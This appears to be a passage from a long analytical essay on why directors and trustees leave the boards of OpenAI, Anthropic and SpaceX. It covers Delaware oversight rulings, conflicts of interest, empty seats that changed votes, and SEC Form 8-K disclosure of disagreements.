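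Chancellor Leo Strine refused to dismiss the shareholders' claims against the directors who had resigned. According to the law firm Davis Polk, he found it "perfectly conceivable" that they had failed in their duty of oversight by not discovering the theft. He also criticised how they left. According to a note by Hunton, another law firm, he said that if they believed the chairman had stolen the business and "simply quit", "I'm not sure that that's a decision that itself is not a breach". They could have used their majority to make the company join the shareholders' lawsuit.

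The second company, the jewellery seller Fuqi International, raised $120 million from investors in July 2009 and announced serious accounting errors the following March, according to Potter Anderson's *Rich v. Chong*. Over the next two years, several directors resigned in protest at how the company had handled an internal investigation. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Rich ex rel. Fuqi Intern. v. Yu Kwai Chong* (2013), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead, and the directors who had resigned remained in the case at that stage. Eckstein and Granov took the ruling to suggest that these directors might have abandoned their duties by not seeing the investigation through.

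Neither judge held a director liable for resigning. Both were deciding whether a lawsuit could continue, a stage at which a court largely assumes the allegations are true. The facts were also extreme, particularly at Puda Coal. Still, Clifford Chance's *A Failure to Monitor* (2013) warned that directors who resign after uncovering serious problems may increase their liability.

Much probably depends on who is left on the board. If Holm resigns from Tallis after giving her evidence to four honest colleagues, a court would have little reason to fault her. If she is the last director willing to challenge the chief executive, leaving looks more like desertion. Perkins Coie's *Director Departures*, a lawyer's advice to uneasy directors, recommended working out what is wrong, doing everything possible to fix it, keeping a record, and briefing those who stay. It also suggested circulating a draft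 statement of the reasons before resigning. Following this advice takes weeks, so a director who leaves suddenly may have had no legal worries.

The rulings apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both incorporated in Delaware. They don't bind courts in Texas, where SpaceX moved its incorporation in 2024. Research cited by Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that outside directors very rarely pay damages with their own money, but directors may still worry about the risk. In a 2009 survey that Fahlenbrach and colleagues also cited, 26 per cent of directors who had resigned or planned to do so gave personal liability and reputation as a reason.

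### Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI

A company can also distance itself from a board. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up, with immediate effect, the observer seat it had gained at OpenAI after the November 2023 crisis. In a letter to OpenAI, it said it had seen the new board make significant progress over the previous eight months, was confident in the company's direction, and no longer needed its limited role as an observer.

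Many commentators thought Microsoft had instead left because even a non-voting board seat made it look closer to OpenAI than it wanted regulators to think. Competition authorities in the European Union, Britain and the United States were examining its relationship with OpenAI, in which it had invested about $13 billion. Apple had reportedly been about to take a similar seat, but OpenAI announced that it would have no board observers and would hold regular meetings with partners and investors instead.

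The competition inquiries explain why Microsoft gave up its seat, and why it did so then, better than its stated reason does, though that reason is plausible. Microsoft had wanted a seat because the old board had dismissed Altman with almost no warning, and by mid-2024 another such surprise looked unlikely. But a non-voting seat takes almost no effort to keep, and most investors would like to know what a board is discussing even when they trust it.

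Some evidence points the other way. European officials had concluded shortly before the letter that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so part of the pressure had eased. Britain's competition authority closed its own review in March 2025 and found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. That was more than four years before Microsoft had an observer, so giving up the seat changed the relationship less than it changed appearances.

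Most likely, both reasons were real and the inquiries determined the timing. There is no sign that Microsoft was worried about the safety of OpenAI's models. It kept its investment and went on selling products based on the models, which a company trying to avoid complicity would be unlikely to do.

### Why directors rarely resign in open protest

By late 2026 no director of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX was publicly known to have resigned in open protest over safety. Toner and McCauley came closest, but they tried to remove the chief executive instead of resigning. They left the board under a settlement and published their main criticisms six months later.

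This absence is weak evidence of how many directors have been worried, because directors of large companies almost never resign in open protest. Eckstein and Granov reviewed the filings of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2016 to 2024. The companies attributed only four of 3,825 director resignations, about one in a thousand, to a disagreement. In those cases, the dispute was often already public.

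If AI companies have had 30 director exits, and their directors protest as rarely as other directors do, the chance of seeing no protests would be about 97 per cent. If AI directors were fifty times as likely to protest, it would still be about 20 per cent. The absence of protests therefore makes it unlikely that AI directors routinely leave in protest, but several may still have left because they were afraid of what their company was building.

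Eckstein and Granov suggested several reasons for keeping quiet besides the hope of future board seats. The Delaware rulings make directors nervous about being sued. Directors also tend to be friendly with their colleagues and don't want to expose them to scrutiny from the press or a regulator. A director who is there for the mission has another reason to stay quiet if she thinks a public dispute would push out the remaining people who share her concerns.

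### Employees who did protest

Staff have been much more outspoken. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, not that it was fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

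Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also said he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed. Two people at the same company publicly agreed about the danger and made opposite choices, so a director's decision to stay doesn't show that she is unafraid.

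David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned the same autumn. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by Mint, he wrote that OpenAI was not taking the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He blamed a culture of optimism about solving problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and wanted new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

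Both men could speak more freely than a director, partly because they had less responsibility for the company. Employees must also protect confidential information, and OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive material. But an employee has no general duty to supervise the chief executive on behalf of stockholders. Strine accused the directors of Puda Coal of leaving the company in the hands of the person they were supposed to watch, an accusation nobody could make against Coxon.

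A director who resigns gives up much more power than a researcher does, including a vote on who runs the company and the right to see its internal papers. Coxon had no such vote, and one researcher's departure rarely stops a project. Employees are powerful mainly when they act together, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. A public resignation may be the most effective thing one worried researcher can do, but a worried director usually has other options, such as calling for an investigation or voting against a release.

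Robinson knew firsthand how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, so his complaint about the pace deserves weight. But neither he nor Coxon sat on a board, so outsiders can learn little from their resignations about what the directors knew or whether they had tried to slow things down.

### The case for joining instead

Paul Christiano, who had stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic, made the opposite choice to Coxon and Robinson when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and can stop the release of a model. In a statement published by the OpenAI Foundation, he wrote that AI had advanced very rapidly in the past year and that alignment remained a difficult technical problem. He said this made the committee's responsibility "more important and more challenging than ever", and that he wanted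 to help.

Christiano therefore gave roughly the same reason for joining that the protesters had given for leaving. The argument is much like Hirschman's case for voice. OpenAI will keep building models whether or not Christiano approves, and somebody will sit on the committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government, so he is more likely than most possible members to notice when a safety test is inadequate. If people like him refuse such seats to avoid complicity, the seats will go to people who know less about safety or worry less about it.

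The main objection to Christiano's appointment is that it gives OpenAI credibility whether or not he changes anything. The Foundation's announcement praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and presented his appointment as strengthening its governance. A regulator or customer who trusts him may now worry less about OpenAI, although outsiders can't see what he argues for in the committee.

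The two effects could cancel out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten dangerous releases would come before the committee over the years, and it would stop five without Christiano and six with him, so four would get through instead of five. Now suppose his reputation reassures outsiders so much that they press OpenAI less hard, and thirteen dangerous releases come up instead of ten. If the committee still stops 60 per cent of them, about five get through, the same as without him. His joining does good only if his effect on the committee's decisions prevents more dangerous releases than the weaker outside pressure adds.

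He also gives up some of his value as an outsider. As a director he must keep the board's business confidential, so he can no longer comment freely on OpenAI's safeguards. In his government role he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including evaluations of other companies' models. While this lasts, the government loses one of its best-qualified evaluators.

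He can resign and take back the credibility he lends OpenAI. If he left after a few months, many people would suspect that something was wrong, even if he gave a bland reason. OpenAI's leaders know this, which gives him some leverage that a less well-known director would not have in an argument. He has less leverage if they think he would leave quietly, or that he would stay through almost anything because he believes the stakes are too high to leave.

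Whether he was right to join depends largely on how the committee uses its power to stop a release. If it delays a model or demands more tests, and OpenAI explains why, outsiders will have some evidence that a critic on the inside makes a difference. They won't be able to judge this if the committee's work stays confidential.

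## Leaving over conflicts of interest, other posts and personal scandal

In April 2024 Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust to lead AI safety work at a US government institute that tests AI models. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he kept a government role and promised to stay out of any work in that role that concerned OpenAI. Both times he had a conflict of interest, because he owed a duty to one organisation and a second duty could have swayed his judgement. Money and family can also cause conflicts, and a director who has a conflict hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

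### When stepping aside is enough

Christiano promised in 2026 to recuse himself. A director who recuses herself tells her colleagues about the conflict, leaves the room while they discuss the matter, and doesn't vote on it. Under Delaware law, the other directors can usually approve a deal between the company and a director's business if she has told them about her interest in it and they have none.

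Suppose Ines Holm is a director of Tallis AI and owns the building where it rents its offices. The board takes about sixty votes a year, and one of them concerns the lease. She can sit that one out and stay on the board. Now suppose her husband starts a rival AI company. She should then resign, because Tallis's release dates, prices, research plans and salaries all matter to his business. If she stayed, she would have to miss perhaps forty of the sixty votes and keep what she heard during the other twenty from him.

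American competition law sometimes forces a director to leave. It bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size, even if they recuse themselves. The ban doesn't cover a director whose spouse runs the competitor, so the board has to use its judgement in that case.

Recusal can also change the result of a vote. If a board of seven is split four to three and one of the four recuses herself, the vote is tied. If she resigned instead, whoever elected her could choose a replacement who can vote, so her side may prefer her to resign, provided somebody fills the seat quickly.

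### Four directors who left OpenAI

Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother Dario. Loeber added that the three had lived together. Recusal would hardly have worked, since almost everything the board discussed would have interested a rival.

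Karnofsky's conflict of interest is enough to explain his exit, though he could also have left because his relatives had failed to remove Sam Altman. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the scientist who went on to start Anthropic had gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers and tried to get Altman removed while Karnofsky was a director. But Karnofsky stayed for months after his relatives had gone. Helen Toner, who had worked for him at the foundation Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September, so someone likely to share many of his concerns was there when he left.

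Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts between his board seat and his venture capital firm's investments in companies that used OpenAI's technology. In 2022 he had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was building its own chatbot. He reportedly complained in private about having to leave, and Altman had reportedly pressed the issue. If so, the decision wasn't entirely Hoffman's, though the conflict was real. He was also a director of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and had held both seats for years despite that conflict.

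Shivon Zilis left without a public explanation like Hoffman's that same March, the month Elon Musk registered xAI. She had stayed on the board for eight months after it became public the previous summer that Musk was the father of her twins. Karnofsky had a family tie too, as his wife worked at OpenAI while he was a director. In both cases OpenAI accepted the tie until the relative started a competitor.

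Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer, joined the board in May 2021. He announced in June 2023 that he was running for president and left the board that summer. A presidential candidate has to take public positions on AI regulation, so he couldn't have avoided the conflict by recusing himself. His reason was the easiest of the four to check because his candidacy was public.

### How innocent exits changed the vote on Altman

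Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, a bare majority. Before Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left, the board had nine members, so dismissing him would have taken five votes.

| Directors | Who had gone | Votes needed | Were those four votes enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Nobody | 5 | No |
| 8 | Hoffman or Zilis | 5 | No |
| 7 | Hoffman and Zilis | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd | 4 | Yes |

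Hurd's exit did not change the number of votes needed for a majority. That number had already dropped to four by the end of March, eight months before anyone used such a majority.

One of the three might have supplied the fifth vote. Zilis shared the complaint about ChatGPT's release, though she was uneasy about how directors later lost their seats. Hoffman was a friend of Altman's. If each had an independent one in five chance of voting for dismissal, the chance that at least one would have done so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. At one in ten each, it is 27 per cent. But even asking them would have risked alerting Altman.

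The same exits also weakened the independent directors as a group. Six of the nine directors had not been employees, so any five of those six could have dismissed Altman without help from inside the company. By November only three were left, so they needed Sutskever. The smaller board made it easier for this group of four to act, but gave a company executive the deciding vote.

None of the three seems to have left to bring this about. If Altman did press Hoffman to go, he probably lost a friendly vote by doing so. The exits had such an effect largely because the seats stayed empty. When Karnofsky left in 2021, by contrast, Toner joined, so the board still had nine members and a majority still took five votes. The failure to fill the later vacancies was less innocent than the exits. As Willison noted, the directors had been quarrelling for over a year, partly about whom to appoint.

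### Departures from Anthropic's trust

In September 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed the first five trustees, whom the company's board had chosen after a year-long search. Of these five, Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Christiano have left, and only Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is still a trustee.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
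| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Bahl and Robinson leave, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

#### Matheny and Christiano

Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments. Anthropic said he left to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). He already ran RAND when he became a trustee, so the job itself can't explain why he left after only a few months. But attention had grown since then, because RAND had reportedly helped the White House with its executive order on AI that October, and by December reporters were asking who had influenced it.

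Christiano's reason is easier to confirm because he started the government job that month. The institute's work included testing models like Anthropic's, so if he had stayed, he would have helped choose the directors of a company whose products his colleagues had to judge.

Anthropic was slow to make Matheny's exit widely known. Stein-Perlman, who followed the trust closely, still thought in late May 2024 that Matheny was a trustee, and corrected himself after learning that Matheny had left months earlier. He also worried that the trust had lost its two experts on AI safety and might not replace them with similar people. That worry has proved fairly accurate. Shah works in global health and Fontaine in national security, while Bernanke is an economist and Stubbs an astrophysicist, and none of them specializes in AI alignment. The two exits, though made for respectable reasons, therefore changed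 the trust's expertise, even though it has since filled most of its seats with capable people.

#### Bahl and Robinson

On 21 January 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". This appeared well down in an announcement about Cuéllar's appointment. Both departing directors praised the company's leaders, and neither gave a reason for leaving.

Bahl and Robinson had been trustees for more than two years, so their colleagues must have renewed their one-year terms at least once. The announcement didn't explain why they left. They may have declined another term, or the other trustees may not have offered one. Neither seems to have left for a new job, because Bahl was still running the charity Evidence Action, as she had been in 2023, and Robinson had moved to the Centre for Effective Altruism well before he left.

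There is little evidence that Anthropic wanted looser ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Robinson runs the movement's best-known organisation, but Shah, who stayed on as chair, once worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to the same movement. Two volunteers with demanding jobs could easily have decided that two years was enough. The friendly statements fit that explanation, though people who leave on much worse terms often sign friendly statements too.

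#### Cuéllar

Anthropic announced in August that Cuéllar had left the trust after seven months to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, and that the trust would choose a successor in its usual way. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. He could not have done both jobs, because as a trustee he would have been electing directors to oversee his own boss, and the trust's members are supposed to be independent of management.

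The more awkward conflict came before he left. When Cuéllar joined the trust in January, he planned to return to Stanford in July and run two programmes there. Within seven months he had agreed to work for Anthropic instead. The announcement didn't give the date his job talks began or describe any recusal during them. During those seven months the trust elected at least one director, Vas Narasimhan, and chose Bernanke as a trustee. There is no evidence that a possible job influenced Cuéllar's votes. But a trustee who hopes a company will hire him has a reason to please it, and resigning on the day he accepts the job doesn't remove the conflict in the weeks before.

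His exit also explains why reports in September 2026 named only Shah, Bernanke and Fontaine. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post wondered whether investors had voted to shrink the trust. They apparently hadn't, since Kahn reported that Stubbs was filling one of two open seats.

Empty seats on the trust matter much as they did at OpenAI. The trust had three members when it elected Narasimhan in April. According to the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, his arrival gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on Anthropic's board. If the trust decides by simple majority, two members were enough to elect him, whereas three would have been needed with all five seats filled.

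### Larry Summers and a scandal outside the company

Larry Summers joined OpenAI's board as part of the settlement of November 2023 and resigned on 19 November 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. A committee of the US House of Representatives had released his emails with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, which came from Epstein's estate. On 17 November, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" and would step back from public commitments.

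In a statement quoted in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025), OpenAI said that Summers had decided to resign and that it respected his decision. It thanked him and mentioned neither Epstein nor the emails. Summers was a little more forthcoming and pointed to the real reason, without repeating it, by describing the resignation as "in line with" his announcement on Monday. He also said he was excited about the company's potential.

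The public record supports him. According to Metz, he also stopped working as a paid commentator for Bloomberg TV and was reported to be leaving the chair of the Center for Global Development, a fellowship at another think tank and a post at Yale. The New York Times decided not to renew his contract as an opinion writer. A director's departure from one board may well be caused by something inside that company, but if he leaves half a dozen unconnected organisations in a week, the cause almost certainly lies with him.

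A shift in control does not explain the departure well. Summers had helped to run the review after which Altman returned to the board, and he had publicly defended Altman against Toner and McCauley, so Altman lost an ally when he left. Distancing from risk does apply, though unusually it was the company that needed distance from the director. Newspapers had reported some of Summers's dealings with Epstein before OpenAI appointed him, which suggests that the publication of the emails prompted his departure.

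Outsiders know why he left but can only guess how much choice he had, because neither his statement nor OpenAI's mentions whether anyone asked him to go. OpenAI's wording would fit a director who offered his resignation unprompted, or one whom the chair had told he could resign or wait for a vote. The two days between his general announcement and his resignation left time for such a conversation, but he might also have needed about that long to write to several organisations.

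### Whether a conflict of interest is just an excuse

Directors who cite a conflict of interest may have other reasons for leaving. Companies choose directors for their experience and connections, so nearly all of them have some conflict to cite when they need a polite reason. Musk's conflict over Tesla was real, for instance, but he had been willing to accept it as long as he was in charge.

An outsider can test the excuse by looking for evidence of the conflict that doesn't depend on the word of the director or the company. Ideally the conflict is also recent, since an old one doesn't explain why the director left now, and too serious for recusal to have resolved.

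When Luke Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024, the company said in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* that he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser gave a more specific reason. He said the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's advocacy on AI policy. In his case, the polite explanation was the company's statement about his other work, not the conflict of interest.

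Kreps, who joined as Muehlhauser left, resigned two years later, and loops could only presume that he had a conflict. That guess has some support. IBM (2025) announced in December that it would buy Confluent, the data company that Kreps co-founded and ran, and quoted him looking forward to its future as part of IBM. IBM sells its own AI models, so an IBM executive on Anthropic's board would have been in a difficult position. But the announcement came more than five months before Kreps resigned, and it doesn't prove that he left because of a conflict.

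| Person | Stated reason | Independent fact | Does the fact support a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | His wife's new company | Anthropic started up in 2021 | Yes |
| Hoffman | His firm's AI investments | He had co-founded Inflection | Yes, but he reportedly left under pressure |
| Hurd | Running for president | His campaign was public | Yes |
| Christiano | Government job | He started it that month | Yes |
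| Cuéllar | Job at Anthropic | Anthropic announced it | Yes |
| Zilis | None in any detail | Musk registered xAI that month | Yes, though nobody cited it at the time |
| Kreps | No conflict stated | IBM was buying his company | Probably |
| Matheny | Possible conflict with RAND's policy work | He already ran RAND; press attention was new | Partly |
| Muehlhauser | To focus on his job, then a conflict with it | He had held both posts for years | Weakly |
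| Bahl and Robinson | End of term | None | No, and nobody claimed one |

In most of these cases, the conflict was more than an excuse. Five people gave reasons that anyone could have checked within a few months, and recusal would have been impractical for all five. The cynical reading is most plausible for Matheny and Muehlhauser, whose conflicts had existed since they took their seats. Even in their cases, a dispute isn't the obvious alternative explanation. AI policy became much more contentious in 2023 and 2024, so a conflict that looked manageable when few people cared about the subject could have become embarrassing without either man changing jobs.

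Showing that a director had a conflict of interest doesn't prove that they left because of it. In early 2023 both Hoffman and D'Angelo sat on OpenAI's board while helping to run businesses that competed with it. Hoffman left that March, but D'Angelo stayed. Hoffman's conflict was arguably worse, because Inflection trained its own models, while D'Angelo's chatbot service mostly gave people access to other companies' models, including OpenAI's. But if Altman did press Hoffman to leave, the outcome may also have depended on which director's conflict he chose to raise.

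## What departing directors may say, and how often it is the whole reason

When Luke Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024, the company said he wanted to focus on his job, but he said the job conflicted with his role on the board. Both explanations were probably true, though his was more informative. What the public learns about a director's exit depends on who writes the announcement, what the law requires it to contain, and what the director would lose by saying more.

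### What keeps directors quiet

A director must keep protecting the company's confidential information after she leaves, and a contract can restrict her further. If Ines Holm signs a non-disparagement clause, she promises not to criticise Tallis AI, even by stating publicly available facts. Vox reported in May 2024 that employees leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI soon dropped the practice and released former employees from the promise, except where it had also promised not to criticise them. Outsiders don't know whether any director of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX has signed such a clause, because exit agreements are normally private.

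A likely lawsuit is another reason for a director to stay silent. If Holm announces that the board ignored her warnings about a product, she tells future plaintiffs that she knew of the danger while she was a director. Her lawyer will be even more eager for her to stay silent since the Delaware rulings on Puda Coal and Fuqi. But once a case reaches court, witnesses have to answer questions under oath. Tasha McCauley said far more about Sam Altman at the Musk trial than she had said publicly before.

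Money matters too, but the shares a director already owns are probably the smaller part of it. Directors of S&P 500 companies earned about $321,000 on average in 2023, and those of other listed companies about $193,000, according to figures cited by Eckstein and Granov. In a survey of mid-sized companies, about 63 per cent of directors' pay came as equity. Suppose Holm owns $400,000 of Tallis shares and sits on two other boards that each pay her $193,000 a year. *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) found that shares fell by about 3 per cent over three days when directors left over a conflict, so a protest might cost her $12,000 on her shares. But Eckstein and Granov also cited research by Cassandra Marshall, who found that directors who resigned in protest lost a net 85 per cent of their board seats over the next five years. At that rate, Holm would eventually lose about $330,000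 a year in directors' pay.

Some of those directors may have been tired of boards and not wanted new seats. Other research that Eckstein and Granov reviewed suggests that directors who dissent while serving tend to gain seats later. Companies seem to like directors who argue in the boardroom but distrust those who resign and tell the newspapers. A director who cares about her career therefore has a reason to object internally and, if she loses, to leave quietly.

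Leaving politely is also the custom. Perkins Coie advised departing directors to leave in a "clear and amicable" manner. A columnist on the website of the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer suspected that chief executives negotiate with unhappy directors to avoid having to report a dispute, and took the terse wording of many announcements as a sign of this. That is only a suspicion, but the company writes the announcement and has its own reasons to avoid attention from investors, journalists and regulators.

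### What a listed company must report

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to report the departure of directors and senior executives under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. Until 2004, as Dewally and Peck noted, companies did not have to disclose whether a director had resigned over a conflict with management.

Suppose Tallis has listed its shares and Holm resigns on a Wednesday. The company has to go through these steps:

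1. Tallis decides whether she resigned because of a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices. The rule applies only if an executive officer knew about the disagreement. If Holm had told the chief executive that skipping safety tests was reckless, it would apply. If she had complained only to another outside director, it might not.
2. If there was such a disagreement, Tallis reports the date, the board committees she sat on, and a brief description of the circumstances that it believes caused her exit, in whole or in part. It also has to attach any letter she wrote about those circumstances. It has four business days, which for a Wednesday resignation means the following Tuesday, according to the timetable in WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024).
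3. Tallis gives Holm a copy of its account no later than the day it files the report. She can answer with a letter stating whether she agrees and, if not, what she disputes.
4. Tallis publishes her letter as an amendment within two business days of receiving it.

The same steps apply when a director refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement.

If Tallis decides that there was no disagreement, it has to report only that Holm left and the date she did. It doesn't have to give a reason or even say that there was no disagreement, although many companies say so. Her formal right of reply is in the part of the rule about disagreements, so in practice it depends partly on Tallis admitting that there was one. She can still force Tallis to address the disagreement by writing to the company. The Woodruff Sawyer column gave the example of the retailer Kohl's, where a list of complaints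 sent after a bland resignation letter led to a new disclosure.

The SEC has taken a fairly broad view of what counts as a disagreement. In 2006 a Hewlett-Packard director resigned over the company's handling of leaks to the press and the board's decision to ask a colleague to resign. The company treated this as a quarrel with its chairman and did not report his reason. In 2007 the SEC decided that it should have. SEC staff still cite the case in guidance, reproduced in PwC's *Section 217. Item 5.02*, that treats a dispute over a company's policy on leaks and a related request to resign as a disagreement about policies or practices. A director who left an AI company over how it tests its models would almost certainly have such a disagreement.

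But the rule leaves the company a lot of discretion. The SEC doesn't specify how long or detailed the "brief description" must be, and if a director has several reasons for leaving, the company may honestly think that only the harmless one mattered. According to the staff guidance in PwC's *Section 117. Item 5.02*, a company also doesn't have to report that a director is discussing or considering resignation, only that she has given notice of a decision. Whether a conversation amounts to notice depends on the facts. Tallis and Holm could therefore spend three weeks privately agreeing on the terms of her exit and still report it on time.

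### Which AI companies the rule covers

SpaceX has had to follow Item 5.02 since it sold shares to the public in June 2026. It added the investor Roelof Botha to its board less than a week after the offering (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX Picks Sequoia's Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO*, 2026). Its filing described the kind of seat he would fill, his term and his committee (SpaceX, 2026). Eckstein and Granov found that companies typically write much more about a director's arrival than about a departure, which usually gets a sentence or two.

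Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so it would now have to report an exit like Muehlhauser's within four business days. If an executive knew that a director was leaving over a disagreement, the company would also have to describe the dispute. The rule does not cover trustees or board observers, however. A member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could resign because she thought Anthropic was becoming reckless, and Item 5.02 would not require the company to report it, even though the trust elects most of the board.

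OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in the autumn of 2026, so it did not have to file an 8-K when a director left. The OpenAI Foundation, as a nonprofit, must name its directors in a public annual tax return. But the return can appear almost a year after the end of the period it covers, and the foundation doesn't have to explain in it why anyone left. OpenAI has usually announced changes to its board promptly, though it decides how much to explain.

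If a rule like Item 5.02 had applied to OpenAI when Elon Musk left in February 2018, its leaders would have had to decide whether his quarrel with them over control and over joining OpenAI to Tesla had helped cause his exit. A statement mentioning only his conflict of interest would have been difficult to defend. The rule would have added nothing to OpenAI's 2025 announcement about Larry Summers, because he left over his own emails and not over anything the company had done.

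### Donald Harrison's exit from SpaceX

Donald Harrison, who runs Google's partnerships and corporate development, had been a director of SpaceX since February 2015, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*. He joined when Google invested in the company. On Wednesday 4 November 2026 he told SpaceX that he was resigning immediately. SpaceX disclosed this two business days before its deadline, though it did so on Friday after the stock market closed, a time when companies often publish awkward news.

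SpaceX said Donald Harrison's decision to resign was not due to any disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices. The same day, Musk wrote on X that Harrison, a "great board member", had left because there were too many conflicts of interest with Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to CNA's *Google executive Donald Harrison resigns from SpaceX board*. SpaceX and Tesla were considering a merger at the time. Musk had said in October that both companies had formed special committees of independent directors to look at one, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections*.

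| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's filing | Harrison left on 4 November, and SpaceX denied that a disagreement was the cause | His actual reason, and any worries he had kept from its executives |
| Musk's post | Musk attributed the exit to conflicts with Alphabet | Which conflicts he meant, why they mattered that week, and whether Harrison agreed |
| The merger committees | A major decision for SpaceX's independent directors was pending | Whether Harrison was on the committee or had a view on the merger |

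SpaceX's statement and Musk's are compatible, because a director can have a conflict of interest without disagreeing with anyone. Neither proves that the departure was friendly. The News International's *Google executive Donald Harrison resigns from SpaceX board after decade* described the resignation as amicable based on the filing, but SpaceX had only denied a disagreement, in wording almost identical to the SEC's rule. Musk's praise is better evidence of goodwill, though chief executives praise nearly everyone who leaves.

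The conflict was real, since Google's Gemini competes with Grok, and Alphabet is both SpaceX's largest shareholder after Musk and its business partner in computing. Harrison had worked for Google throughout his eleven years on the board, but the conflict became much more serious in February 2026, when SpaceX took over xAI. The American ban on large competitors sharing directors or officers may have applied to him from then on. The ban gives a person a year to leave after such a change, so even if it did apply, he could have stayed until February 2027.

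That still doesn't explain why he left in November, but the merger might. Tesla's driverless taxis compete with those of Waymo, which Alphabet owns, so a combined company would have competed with Alphabet in two businesses. Harrison would have seen confidential plans for both. Alphabet also had a large financial interest in the merger's terms, since its stake would lose value if SpaceX gave too many of its shares for Tesla. Most other SpaceX shareholders shared that interest, so it didn't disqualify him, but a lawyer might reasonably have told him to leave before serious negotiations began.

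He may instead have left because he opposed the merger or expected shareholders to sue over it. Tesla's directors faced such a lawsuit after the company bought SolarCity, another company linked to Musk, in 2016. *Fight or flee*, by Arena, Dewally and Peck, found that outside directors usually stay when a company's own managers offer to buy it, so an exit during talks between two Musk companies looks a little unusual. But the comparison is rough, because few outside directors in that position work for a competitor. If Harrison had told Musk that he was leaving because he opposed the merger, SpaceX would have taken a legal risk by denying any disagreement, but he could have kept his opinion to himself.

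Alphabet may simply have wanted to be able to sell its SpaceX shares. An investor with an executive on a company's board has to be more careful about trading that company's shares, because the executive knows things other investors don't. On the day SpaceX announced the resignation, Google reported a slightly larger holding, about 555 million shares, up from 551.2 million. Such reports usually describe holdings at the end of the previous quarter, so the increase seems to be only weak evidence against an imminent sale.

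Most plausibly, the conflict was genuine and the merger made it urgent, but the public record doesn't settle this. The press reports quoted an explanation from Musk but none from Harrison, and Musk had not said who was on SpaceX's committee. Harrison was one of six directors whom SpaceX considered independent, so his membership was possible but far from certain. If the companies agree to merge, the document they send to shareholders should describe the negotiations and name the committee's members. If Harrison was on it, the merger would become a much stronger explanation for his exit.

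### How often companies report a disagreement

SpaceX's denial of a disagreement was typical. Eckstein and Granov found about one reported disagreement per thousand departures from S&P 500 companies, though this figure understates how often directors protest. It is based on four filings, which covered twelve directors, several of whom left together. The departures also included those of senior executives, whose disagreements companies don't have to report.

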